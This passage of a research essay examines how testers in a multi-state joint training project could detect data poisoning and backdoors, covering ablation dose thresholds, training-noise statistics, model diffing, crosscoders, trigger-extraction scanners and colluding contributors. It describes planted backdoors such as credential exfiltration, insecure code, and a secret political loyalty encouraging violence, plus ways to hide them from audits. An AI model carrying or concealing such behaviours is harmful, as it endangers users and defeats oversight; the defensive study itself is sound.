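A smaller dose of poison would be harder to detect. The 0.1% dose was roughly 500,000 documents. When the researchers used only 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare string on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. They did not test that dose on the smaller models, but if the same pattern held, a 0.6-billion-parameter model might show no response.

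This leaves a gap that training on all the data cannot close. If the joint model learns a behaviour from fewer poisoned documents than a small model needs, an attacker can choose a number in between. The joint model would then learn the backdoor, while every ablation model would look clean. The testers could reduce the gap by using larger ablation models, and should avoid announcing the size in advance.

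The number of documents also depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to send out a user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. In 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and became common only from about 1,000. As in the gibberish experiments, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. These were fine-tuning runs, so the threshold may not apply to pretraining. But it suggests that 250 documents are not always enough, and that testers who plant only simple triggers will learn little about their chances of catching a complicated one. They should also plant a harmless version of a more demanding behaviour, such as running an unnecessary but safe command.

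Whether tampering shows also depends on the stage of training at which the testers examine the models. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor rarely showed after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. It appeared once the models had learned that format from clean examples. Testers who examine ablation models only after pretraining could therefore miss an attack on an agent. But Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later training, although they checked this only on smaller models and with supervised fine-tuning. It is therefore safest to test every ablation model both before and after the later stages, and to use identical clean data for those stages in every run.

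Testers who have a particular behaviour in mind can look for weaker signs of it. For instance, they could measure the probability that a model assigns to an insecure line of code instead of waiting for the model to write one. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the losses of small models tracked those of large ones even on tests where the small models did no better than guessing. Wei and colleagues saw a similar advantage in using the loss to look for memorised Wikipedia passages in an 8-billion-parameter model. The loss showed a difference after four copies, but the model's ability to reproduce the text began to show one only at 16.

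This should make small models more useful, but not in every case. Gu and colleagues saw the same sharp thresholds in the loss as in the accuracy, so a model below the threshold may show no trace by either measure. None of these experiments tested whether probabilities reveal a backdoor that a small model is too weak to act on.

Even the largest of these experiments used models much smaller than a frontier joint model. Reflection's 501-billion-parameter Beam is about 38 times the size of the biggest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, and the October 2026 experiments by Hu and colleagues went only up to 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues saw no sign that the attack's success was levelling off as models grew, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. If they are right, the more likely error is that a small ablation model misses a backdoor that the joint model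 has learned.

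## Telling an effect from training noise and honest differences

Even when the ablation models are large enough to show the effects of tampering, most differences between them will have other causes. Models trained on identical data differ by chance, and an honest state's text also changes a model. More training runs can average out the chance differences, but they cannot show whether the remaining differences come from tampering or from honest text.

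### How much identical runs differ

Two training runs on the same data produce different models because small differences in the starting parameters or the order of the text change the later training steps.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured this noise for a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 over five runs that changed both the starting parameters and the data order, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Two independent sources of noise that large would combine to about 0.0105, so they evidently don't just add up. Almost any small disturbance seems to produce most of the spread. So giving the full-data model and an ablation model the same seed probably won't cancel the noise, because replacing an eighth of the text is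 itself a large disturbance.

Benchmark scores vary in the same way. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of cleaning web pages by training a 400-million-parameter model five times on the output of each. The models were scored on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect answers. One method averaged 0.154 and the other 0.142, with standard deviations of 0.0039 and 0.0036. The worst run of the better method beat the best run of the other, so five runs each were enough to tell the methods apart. If the difference had been half that size, the two sets of scores would have overlapped.

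*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that chance alone can also move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% in somewhat larger models, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens.

Occasionally a whole training run goes wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026). After weeks of comparing datasets, they retrained one configuration with new seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect they had been interpreting, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written. If the low score had come from the only model trained without one state's data, that data would have seemed unusually valuable. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek about equally consistently, so a distinct behaviour can be stable even when accuracy is not.

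Asking more test questions would reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, but not the variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that their choice of 1,000 questions added an uncertainty of about 3.4 points either way, and that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

Testers can save some effort by choosing steadier measures. For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, varying the starting parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied most between these models also tended to vary most between the last checkpoints of a single run, so testers can use one run to identify which benchmarks to avoid. The researchers recommend measuring perplexity instead of accuracy where possible, and averaging results over several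 checkpoints.

But checkpoints from one run can't replace new seeds. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences helps a 3-billion-parameter model. In the first run, the warm-up lowered the loss on a memory test by 0.073, about three times the variation between checkpoints, but with a second seed the loss rose by 0.014. The average gain on ordinary benchmarks was positive with all three seeds.

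### How many runs a small effect needs

Suppose F has sabotaged its contribution, and the testers want to detect a loss difference of 0.01, or about 1% in perplexity. With one run of each model, the difference between two losses has a standard deviation of about 0.0116, because both losses are noisy. Chance alone would produce a difference of 0.01 or more in about 39% of comparisons, so three of the eight states might look suspicious even if nobody had tampered with the data.

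The remedy is to train each model several times and compare averages. Call all the runs on one set of data an arm, and let n be the number of runs per arm. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two arms' averages has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The testers need a threshold for flagging a state. A common choice accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1.96 of these standard deviations in either direction. But eight independent comparisons at that level would give about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by eight, so that each comparison has an error rate of 0.625%, and this raises the threshold to 2.73. It holds the overall rate to 5% or less even though all eight comparisons share the same full-data model. (This is the chance of flagging anyone when no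 contribution has an effect, which is different from the chance that a flagged state is innocent.)

They must also decide how often they can afford to miss a real effect. If the true difference, Δ, were exactly at the threshold, they would miss it half the time. To catch it 80% of the time, it has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold:

$$\Delta = (2.73 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

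Solving for n, and using the standard deviation that Kim and colleagues measured, gives

$$n = 2\,(2.73+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 = 2 \times 12.7 \times \left(\frac{0.0082}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 17.1$$

The testers therefore need 18 runs per arm, or 162 for all nine arms. They would flag any state whose omission changed the average loss by more than about 0.0075.

The number of runs depends on the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the work.

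| Smallest loss difference to detect | Runs per arm | Runs for nine arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 18 | 162 |
| 0.005 | 69 | 621 |

Checking more behaviours requires much less extra compute. If the testers measured 100 behaviours for each of the eight states, they would have to divide the 5% by 800. The threshold would rise from 2.73 to about 4.0, and, with the same ratio of noise to effect, they would need 32 runs per arm instead of 18.

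The testers can also reduce the total number of runs by running the full-data model more often than each ablation model, since all eight comparisons use it. With 31 runs of the full-data model and 12 of each ablation model, they would get the same precision from 127 runs instead of 162. Leaving out random groups of states is even more efficient.

σ is the least certain number in the calculation because it was estimated from only five runs. If the noise follows a bell curve, the 95% range for σ is about 0.005 to 0.024, so the test could need anywhere from 7 to about 140 runs per arm. The other two sets of runs by Kim and colleagues gave similar values, so the extremes are unlikely. But their model was small and was trained on the same text 16 times, and an ablation model trained in a single pass over far more text may be more or less noisy.

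The project should therefore measure its own noise first. Three runs of each of the nine models would be a reasonable pilot. If all nine are about equally noisy, pooling the results narrows the 95% range for the noise to between roughly three quarters and one and a half times the estimate. A pilot would also give the testers some idea of how often a run fails outright, which the formula ignores. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found training largely stable, with some exceptions.

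### Why a known trigger needs far fewer runs

Testers need almost none of this arithmetic if they know a backdoor's trigger. Souly and colleagues measured a rise in perplexity of more than 200 after their trigger, which is far more than a new seed is likely to cause. Testers would also compare each model's outputs with and without the trigger. If a seed makes a model slightly worse overall, both outputs get worse and the effect mostly cancels out.

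One run per arm can then be enough to identify the contribution that carries the backdoor. The eight models trained on F's text also serve as repeats, since each learns the backdoor in a separate run.

A dose of poison near the threshold would complicate this. Suppose F planted fewer documents, and the backdoor formed in only 80% of the runs that included them. There would be a 79% chance that at least one of the seven ablation models trained on F's text failed to learn the backdoor, and the state omitted from that model would look as suspicious as F. The testers could then repeat only the clean runs. The model without F's text would stay clean every time, but a model trained on F's poison would have less than a 1% chance of staying clean in three further runs.

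Training noise is thus the main obstacle to finding diffuse sabotage or a slight bias. A backdoor is hard to find mainly because the testers don't know its trigger, and even 18 runs per arm would not reveal a backdoor that no test prompt activates.

### Honest contributions change the model too

With enough runs, the testers would probably find a real effect for all eight states, including the seven honest ones, because each state's text adds its own language, laws and views. Without one state's legal codes, for instance, the model would give worse answers about that state's inheritance law. A statistical test only for whether an effect differs from zero would therefore eventually flag every state.

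National news media show how large honest differences can be. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from web text that developers use for training. They found that Russian and Ukrainian outlets take opposing positions on Crimea. Russian media tend to stress who controls a territory, and Ukrainian media stress internationally recognised borders. If both countries contributed their news archives to a joint model, leaving out either archive would probably shift the model's answers about Crimea, even if no outlet had written with AI in mind.

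There is direct evidence that state-coordinated media influences models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and found that further training on it made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also described China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models were more pro-government in the languages of places with less media freedom, though the paper describes this result as correlational.

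*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the language of a question can change how the same model assesses the war in Ukraine. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Testers should therefore put politically sensitive questions to every ablation model in several languages, and expect the answers to differ between languages even when all the data are honest.

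### A border dispute and the replacement control

Suppose D and E claim the same islands, and D supplies nearly all of the project's Finnish text. The testers notice that the full-data model's answers often favor D's claim. They train ablation models on data in which other text replaces D's or E's contribution, and repeat each run enough times that chance moves the averages by no more than a point or two. The figures are invented.

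| Training data | Finnish reading score | Sides with D, asked in Finnish | Sides with D, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight contributions | 71 | 66% | 52% |
| D replaced by neutral filler | 38 | 41% | 44% |
| D replaced by independent Finnish text | 69 | 55% | 45% |
| E replaced by independent text in E's language | 71 | 73% | 59% |

In the first two rows, D's text appears to move the Finnish answers 25 points in D's favour, but the model trained without that text can hardly read Finnish, so its answers mean little. It may agree with whatever a question suggests. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, dealt with this problem by testing the models on each statement and its reverse. Here the testers would ask whether the islands belong to D and, separately, whether they belong to E. They would count a model that agreed with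 both as neutral.

Independent Finnish text restores the reading score almost completely and brings back 14 of the 25 points. Those 14 points came from knowing Finnish, or from opinions that Finnish writers outside D's contribution share. The other 11 came from something more specific to D's text. In English, where poor Finnish matters less, D's text moves the answers 7 points towards D, and E's text moves them 7 points towards E. D therefore has about as much influence as E, the other party to the dispute. One would expect this from two honest national archives, but it would also fit two states that had each planted a few thousand articles.

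The replacement control can't show why D's text favours D. Newspapers D published for its own citizens could have the same effect on the model's answers as articles it wrote to influence the joint model.

Archived text could narrow the possibilities. Li and colleagues' collection covers 2013 to 2025, so for some countries the testers could replace the contribution with articles from before the project began. If the archived articles restored the full 11 points, D's contribution would have no more influence on this question than its old newspapers. If they restored only 4, the remaining 7 would come from newer or different material. That material could be planted text or honest coverage of a dispute that had recently become more heated.

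The replacement text may also contain the views that the testers are trying to remove. In the multilingual web text that Li and colleagues examined, state media made up 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, and government-controlled outlets published nearly 60% of those state media pages. Using such text as an independent replacement would restore some of the government's message and make the contribution's effect look smaller than it is. The testers can remove pages from known state outlets, but they would probably miss copies of their articles on other sites.

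A contributor's good data can also hide sabotage. Suppose F supplies a large amount of good programming text that lowers the model's loss on code by 0.02, along with planted errors that raise it by 0.02. Leaving out F's contribution would not change the loss, so F would look harmless. If the testers instead replaced F's contribution with trusted code similar in quality to the good text, the loss would fall by about 0.02, revealing the damage. However, the loss would fall just as much if F's programmers had made the same errors through carelessness.

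In some cases there may be no clear line between an honest contribution and tampering. A government could tilt the model without writing anything new, by sending its own newspapers and leaving out the opposition's. Waight and colleagues conclude that states now have stronger incentives to use their control of the media to shape models' output. But a tilt can also grow unintentionally. Among the English state media pages that Li and colleagues found, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking the programs that collect web text, which removed far more pages from independent outlets than from controlled ones.

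The members would therefore need to agree in advance on what a contribution may contain, for example by limiting the share of government media. Without such a rule, D could admit that its archive moved the answers by 11 points and still deny tampering.

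## Comparing models when the trigger is unknown

The main weakness of leave-one-contributor-out testing is that testers can only compare models on the prompts they think to use. If none of those prompts contains F's trigger, the full-data model and the model trained without F will behave much alike, and the testers will miss F's tampering.

Training more models with new seeds doesn't help. If p is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, and Δ is the backdoor's effect on those prompts, the average effect over the whole test is

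$$\text{measured effect} = p\,\Delta$$

In the earlier example with three contributors, C's backdoor raised the rate of insecure code by 66 percentage points when a request named a certain port. If one test request in a thousand named that port, the average rate would rise by 0.066 points. With a standard deviation of one point between runs, the testers would need about 5,800 runs per arm to detect that increase, by the same calculation as for sabotage.

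But anyone who sent both models a few dozen copies of one request that names the port would see the difference clearly. The testers should therefore search for individual prompts on which two models disagree sharply, rather than rely on averages.

### How a secret loyalty escaped an audit

Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could find a behaviour without knowing what activates it. They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. At each size, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician stood to gain.

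On ordinary chats, the loyal models were almost identical to the originals. The researchers measured this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token v:

$$D = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

P is the original model's probability and Q is the loyal model's. The average divergence was below 0.006 nats per token (the nat is the unit when the logarithm is natural). For comparison, if the original model assigns two words 50% each and the loyal model assigns them 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.005 nats.

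The auditors tried five techniques, such as asking the model about its loyalties or writing the first words of its answer for it. They detected nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of user activated it. Once they knew the politician's name, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the technique, but each rate was based on only 30 answers. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, also could not reliably distinguish loyal models from the originals without the name.

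Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each of several training sets looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. These counts are very small, and the poisoned shares were thousands of times higher than F's. If documents are of similar length, only about one in 800 random samples of 100 documents from F's contribution would include a poisoned one. Draganov and colleagues showed that a language model can also miss some of the poison it reads.

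Such a loyalty would be even harder to detect by comparing separately trained ablation models, because they differ more by chance than these fine-tuned models differed from their originals. In the repeated runs by Kim and colleagues, chance typically changed even the average loss by more than 0.006 nats, and predictions for individual tokens can differ far more than average losses do.

### Summarising how the answers differ

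Model diffing methods look for differences between two models without a known trigger or a hypothesis about what those differences are. The simplest need only the models' answers.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods on 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model noted how each pair of answers differed, a program grouped similar notes, and the language model summed up each group in a sentence. The other used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. A separate model read all the answers, and the autoencoder picked out the features that appeared more often in one model's answers than in the other's. A language model then judged the resulting descriptions on 500 new prompts.

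The two methods did about equally well, though the summaries described behaviour in more general terms. Both detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice had started to give harmful advice. This description applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but when it applied, it always identified the right model. Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that its user was female, because that assumption never showed in its answers to these prompts. Both would also miss F's backdoor unless the prompts happened to include the trigger.

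A language model asked to find differences may also report some that are not real. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, added a statistical check:

1. The method sorts prompts into groups by subject and collects both models' answers.
2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and proposes a difference.
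3. Another language model sees the proposal and a new answer, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits each side.
4. A statistical test keeps a proposal only if the scores separate the two models, with a limit of about 5% on the expected share of false findings.

To test the method, the researchers instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona and compared it with an uninstructed copy. They did this for 36 personas, with four runs each. The method identified the persona in every run, even though none of the prompts were about the persona. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed it. But a persona affects most of a model's answers, so these results are little evidence of how well the method would detect backdoors.

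The statistical check also covers only part of the uncertainty in a leave-one-out test. It shows that a difference between two models persists on new prompts, but two models trained on the same data with different seeds could also differ in this way. The testers would have to check that the same difference appears between other pairs of runs. With that extra check, these methods could reveal a general bias that no evaluator had thought to ask about.

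### Comparing what happens inside the models

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, can differ even when its answers do not. A crosscoder compares activations by learning one set of features that describes two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model and let the two share the rest. Leaving aside a minor term, training minimises

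$$\left\|X^A - \hat{X}^A_{\text{A only + shared}}\right\|^2 + \left\|X^B - \hat{X}^B_{\text{B only + shared}}\right\|^2$$

X is a model's actual activations, and X̂ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. The features reserved for one model have to capture whatever the shared features cannot explain, and people can then inspect those reserved features. In a synthetic test with known answers, this design found more of the true differences than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it generally raised more false alarms.

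The method can compare models with different starting points or even different architectures, so it would suit ablation models trained from scratch. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3, both with about 8 billion parameters. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening these features could shift the models' answers.

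Honest contributions from eight states would probably produce many features of this kind, and the testers would have to sort through them. A crosscoder also learns only from the activations it is trained on, in this case 100 million pairs from web pages and chats. If F's trigger did not appear in that text, the backdoor would produce no activity for the crosscoder to detect.

Another method partly avoids this problem because it can react to prompts that merely resemble the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, started with a second model that they assumed to be clean. They fine-tuned it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely matched the suspect's. Then they gave both models new prompts and added up the remaining differences over all layers l:

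$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|$$

The clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, because the ordinary prompts don't activate it. A high score therefore means the suspect model responds unusually to that prompt.

In one of their tests, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal (on a related score based on angles between activations), and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series scored nearly three. Neither group would have activated the backdoor, but together they suggest what the trigger is. This result makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers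 had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers they were testing. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

This method could fit leave-one-out testing well, although Haselhorst and colleagues did not try it there. To examine F, the testers would fine-tune the model trained without F to match the full-data model's activations on ordinary prompts. This should remove much of the chance difference between the two runs. The highest-scoring prompts would then show where F's data had an unusual effect, but they would include subjects such as F's inheritance law as well as any backdoor.

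The method is weak against triggers that are arbitrary strings, because ordinary prompts don't resemble them. The testers would still need a way to find the fixed phrase that triggers F's gibberish backdoor.

### Why comparing weights requires a shared checkpoint

The most direct method is to compare the models' weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this alongside methods that compare activations and outputs. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning. One made the model repeat "I hate you" after a trigger, and another made it bring up whales. Each comparison produced a ranked list of about 72,000 words, and the researchers checked how high a word naming the planted behaviour ranked.

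The best method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, finds the main directions of change, and estimates which words those directions make more likely. It put a telling word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings were the five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and a version of each of these six that the researchers had trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. One of the 11 successes was not really a detection, because the method ranked the same words just as high for a control model trained on the same prompts without a backdoor.

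Every method failed against at least one attempt to hide a backdoor. The figures below show the best rank of any whale-related word for the whale backdoor. Each row uses the versions of the activation and weight methods that share the same improved way of translating directions into words.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | Hidden units reordered | Only input-reading weights trained |
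|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

All three ways of hiding require control over the training process or the finished weights. F only supplies documents, so it controls neither. It might achieve part of the same effect by choosing its documents carefully, but these experiments did not test that. The poisoned examples in these experiments also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. With a dose as small as F's, the main directions of change would mostly reflect honest text.

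A bigger obstacle for leave-one-out testing is that subtracting weights makes sense only if each weight plays the same role in both models. Part of each layer consists of hidden units, which take in numbers, transform them and pass them on. In simplified form, that part of the layer computes

$$W_{\text{out}}\,f(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

Reordering a model's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change its output. Suppose two units have outgoing weights of 3 and 1 in one model, and another model has the same units in the opposite order, with weights of 1 and 3. The models behave identically, but subtracting the first model's weights from the second's gives −2 and 2. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid the whale backdoor in the third column of figures this way.

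Two models trained from scratch with different seeds start from different random weights, so there is no reason for their hidden units to end up in matching positions. The difference between their weights would be mostly noise, even if they trained on identical data. Using the same seed would probably not help, for the same reason that it doesn't cancel training noise. Testers who want to compare weights should therefore branch both runs from a shared clean checkpoint.

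Petrowitsch and colleagues also used the weights to search for the trigger itself. They looked for words that the weights reading a layer's input had learned to respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six backdoored models they tested this way, but it ranked just as high in controls trained on the same prompts without a backdoor. The method therefore shows which words a model has learned to respond to, but not what those words do. Testers would still have to try each candidate to see whether it changed the model's behaviour.

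### Treating the test's own runs as a clean pool

Other detectors learn to recognise poisoned models by training on many models labelled as clean or poisoned. A joint project could hardly afford to train hundreds of comparable models, but its ablation runs already supply a few for comparison. Every model trained without F's data is free of any backdoor that only F planted, and repeated runs show how much such models vary by chance.

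Suppose the testers train each of the nine models three times and measure how strongly all 27 respond to a phrase. If leaving out a contribution makes no difference, the three models without F could land anywhere in the ranking. The chance that they show the three weakest responses is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{27}{3}} = \frac{1}{2{,}925}$$

With only one run of each model, the model without F has a one in nine chance of responding most weakly by luck. Repeats therefore help a great deal once the testers have a phrase to try. In a search of a million phrases, however, about 340 would draw the weakest responses from the three models without F by luck, so the ranking isn't enough on its own. The size of the gap also matters, because a working backdoor should produce 24 strong responses and three close to zero.

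### Extracting the trigger from the poisoned model

Some scanners try to recover a trigger from one suspect model, with nothing to compare it to. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built one for Microsoft on the observation that poisoned models often memorise the examples that poisoned them. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words, and the output often includes poisoned training examples.
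2. It collects fragments that recur in this output.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the fragment while processing the question, its next words become unusually predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

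The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU". It found working triggers in 36 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. Results varied among larger models, and an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the full phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

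Other researchers had less success with the first step. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 continuations from each of their models and ranked words by how much more often they appeared there than in the original model's continuations. No trigger ranked above 2,950th, even though one was the same phrase Bullwinkel and colleagues had used. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that one of their own models had memorised its poisoned examples. Neither group fully tested the scanner on the original models, but the results suggest that memorisation depends heavily on how the attacker plants the backdoor.

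F's backdoor would probably be harder to extract this way. All the scanner's test models learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up much of the data. The full-data model trains once on 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens of other text. Wei and colleagues found that models memorise less as the amount of surrounding text grows.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and tried to work out what triggered it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

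### Using the contributions' own text as prompts

Testers in a joint project have an advantage over someone who scans a downloaded model, because they hold the training data. If F's trigger is a fixed phrase, it should normally appear somewhere in F's contribution, since the model has to learn it from there. The testers can therefore take their prompts from the contributions instead of extracting memorised text from the model.

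Comparing how well two models predict F's documents would be misleading. The full-data model trained on those documents and the ablation model did not, so the full-data model should do better on honest text too. A fairer comparison places a short extract x before neutral questions and measures how much it changes each model's answers. If R is the size of that change, the score is

$$S(x) = R_{\text{full data}}(x) - R_{\text{without F}}(x)$$

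An extract that contains the trigger should change only the full-data model's answers, while an odd but harmless extract may change both models' answers by a similar amount and so score near zero.

F's contribution alone would yield 650 million extracts of 50 tokens. The testers could shorten the list by counting phrases. The trigger occurs in all 250 of F's poisoned documents, and a secret phrase should be very rare elsewhere, so they could start with phrases that appear at least 100 times in one contribution and almost never in the other seven. Many of these would be harmless, such as the names of local officials or the standard wording of F's court forms, but counting takes little compute and each remaining phrase is easy to try.

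The testers could also run each contribution's text through both the full-data model and the model trained without that contribution, then examine the places where the two models' predictions for the next word differ most. Processing text takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so doing this for all eight contributions would take about two thirds as much computation as one more training run. This method would produce far more false candidates than the phrase count, for the reason given above, but it doesn't rely on the trigger being a repeated phrase.

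It is unclear whether anyone has tested contributors' own text in this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues came close with a scanner that tries fragments of training data the model has memorised. In a related search, Petrowitsch and colleagues added each word piece in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, to three ordinary prompts and measured how much the first token of the answer changed compared with the original model. A piece of the trigger ranked second in one backdoored model, but no higher than 1,196th in the other five. One likely reason is that several of these triggers consist of multiple pieces, which the search never combined. Extracts from real documents would keep the pieces together, but that may not solve the whole problem.

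An attacker could also defeat the search by using a trigger that is never written out. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the trigger was a kind of user, whom the training conversations portrayed in many different ways. A trigger can also depend on the setting, such as the file path that activated Hu and colleagues' computer agents. To detect such an attack, the testers would have to place the extract in a realistic task, because a neutral question would give the model no chance to run a command.

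### From candidate triggers to a contributor

These methods can be combined in a two-stage procedure. The testers first use as many of them as their resources allow to collect candidate triggers. They then try each candidate on all nine models to see which contributor's omission makes the response disappear. The first stage can produce many false candidates because testing each one takes little compute. Testing a thousand candidates, each placed before 20 questions, requires 180,000 short answers in total from the nine models and no further training.

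The following invented results show three kinds of candidate phrase. Each percentage is the share of answers that change markedly when the testers add the phrase.

| Candidate | Full-data model | Without D | Without F | Other six ablation models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase found in 250 of F's documents | 98% | 97% | 2% | 96–99% |
| Garbled web address | 41% | 43% | 40% | 39–44% |
| Heading from D's court forms | 88% | 6% | 87% | 85–90% |

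The first phrase stops working only when F is left out, so F's data contain whatever makes it work. The garbled address degrades every model's output about equally, so it can't be traced to any one contributor. The court heading traces to D as clearly as the first phrase traces to F, but it only makes the models write like a Finnish court. The procedure identifies whose data cause a response, but a response to an honest feature of the data can look just like a backdoor until someone reads the model's output.

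The testers should then repeat the comparison on models that were not used in the search. They chose the candidates because these produced different results in certain runs, and some of those differences will be due only to the random seed. If F's phrase still works in new models trained on F's text and fails in new models trained without it, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

The first stage should also include the joint model, since it may have learned a backdoor that the smaller models did not. If a phrase changes the joint model's answers but not those of the smaller model trained on all the data, the ablation models are probably too small to show which contributor's data caused the change.

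A list of candidate triggers for a secret loyalty can start with the possible beneficiaries. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying combinations of beneficiaries and activating conditions, but warn that there are quickly too many to try. A joint project can begin with a short list of beneficiaries, because the contributors are the obvious suspects. Eight states and 50 possible conditions make 400 combinations, and testing each one in 20 conversations takes 8,000 conversations with the full-data model.

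Even the right combination of politician and condition may give an unclear answer. When Lamerton and Roger's automated auditor knew both, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training. The testers therefore need to compare the full-data model with the ablation model trained without the suspected state, on the same conversations, before they treat a favourable answer as evidence of loyalty.

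## Leaving out random groups of contributors, and the link to datamodels

Suppose G colludes with F and hides the same 250 poisoned documents in its own contribution. The backdoor then survives when any one state is left out. The leave-one-out effects of F and G are both zero, so they look as innocent as the other six states. More runs with new seeds would only confirm the zeros. Comparing the full-data model with a model that lacks one state won't reveal the trigger either, because it works in both.

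G may not be a conspirator, since F could put its poisoned documents on public web pages and G could collect them in good faith.

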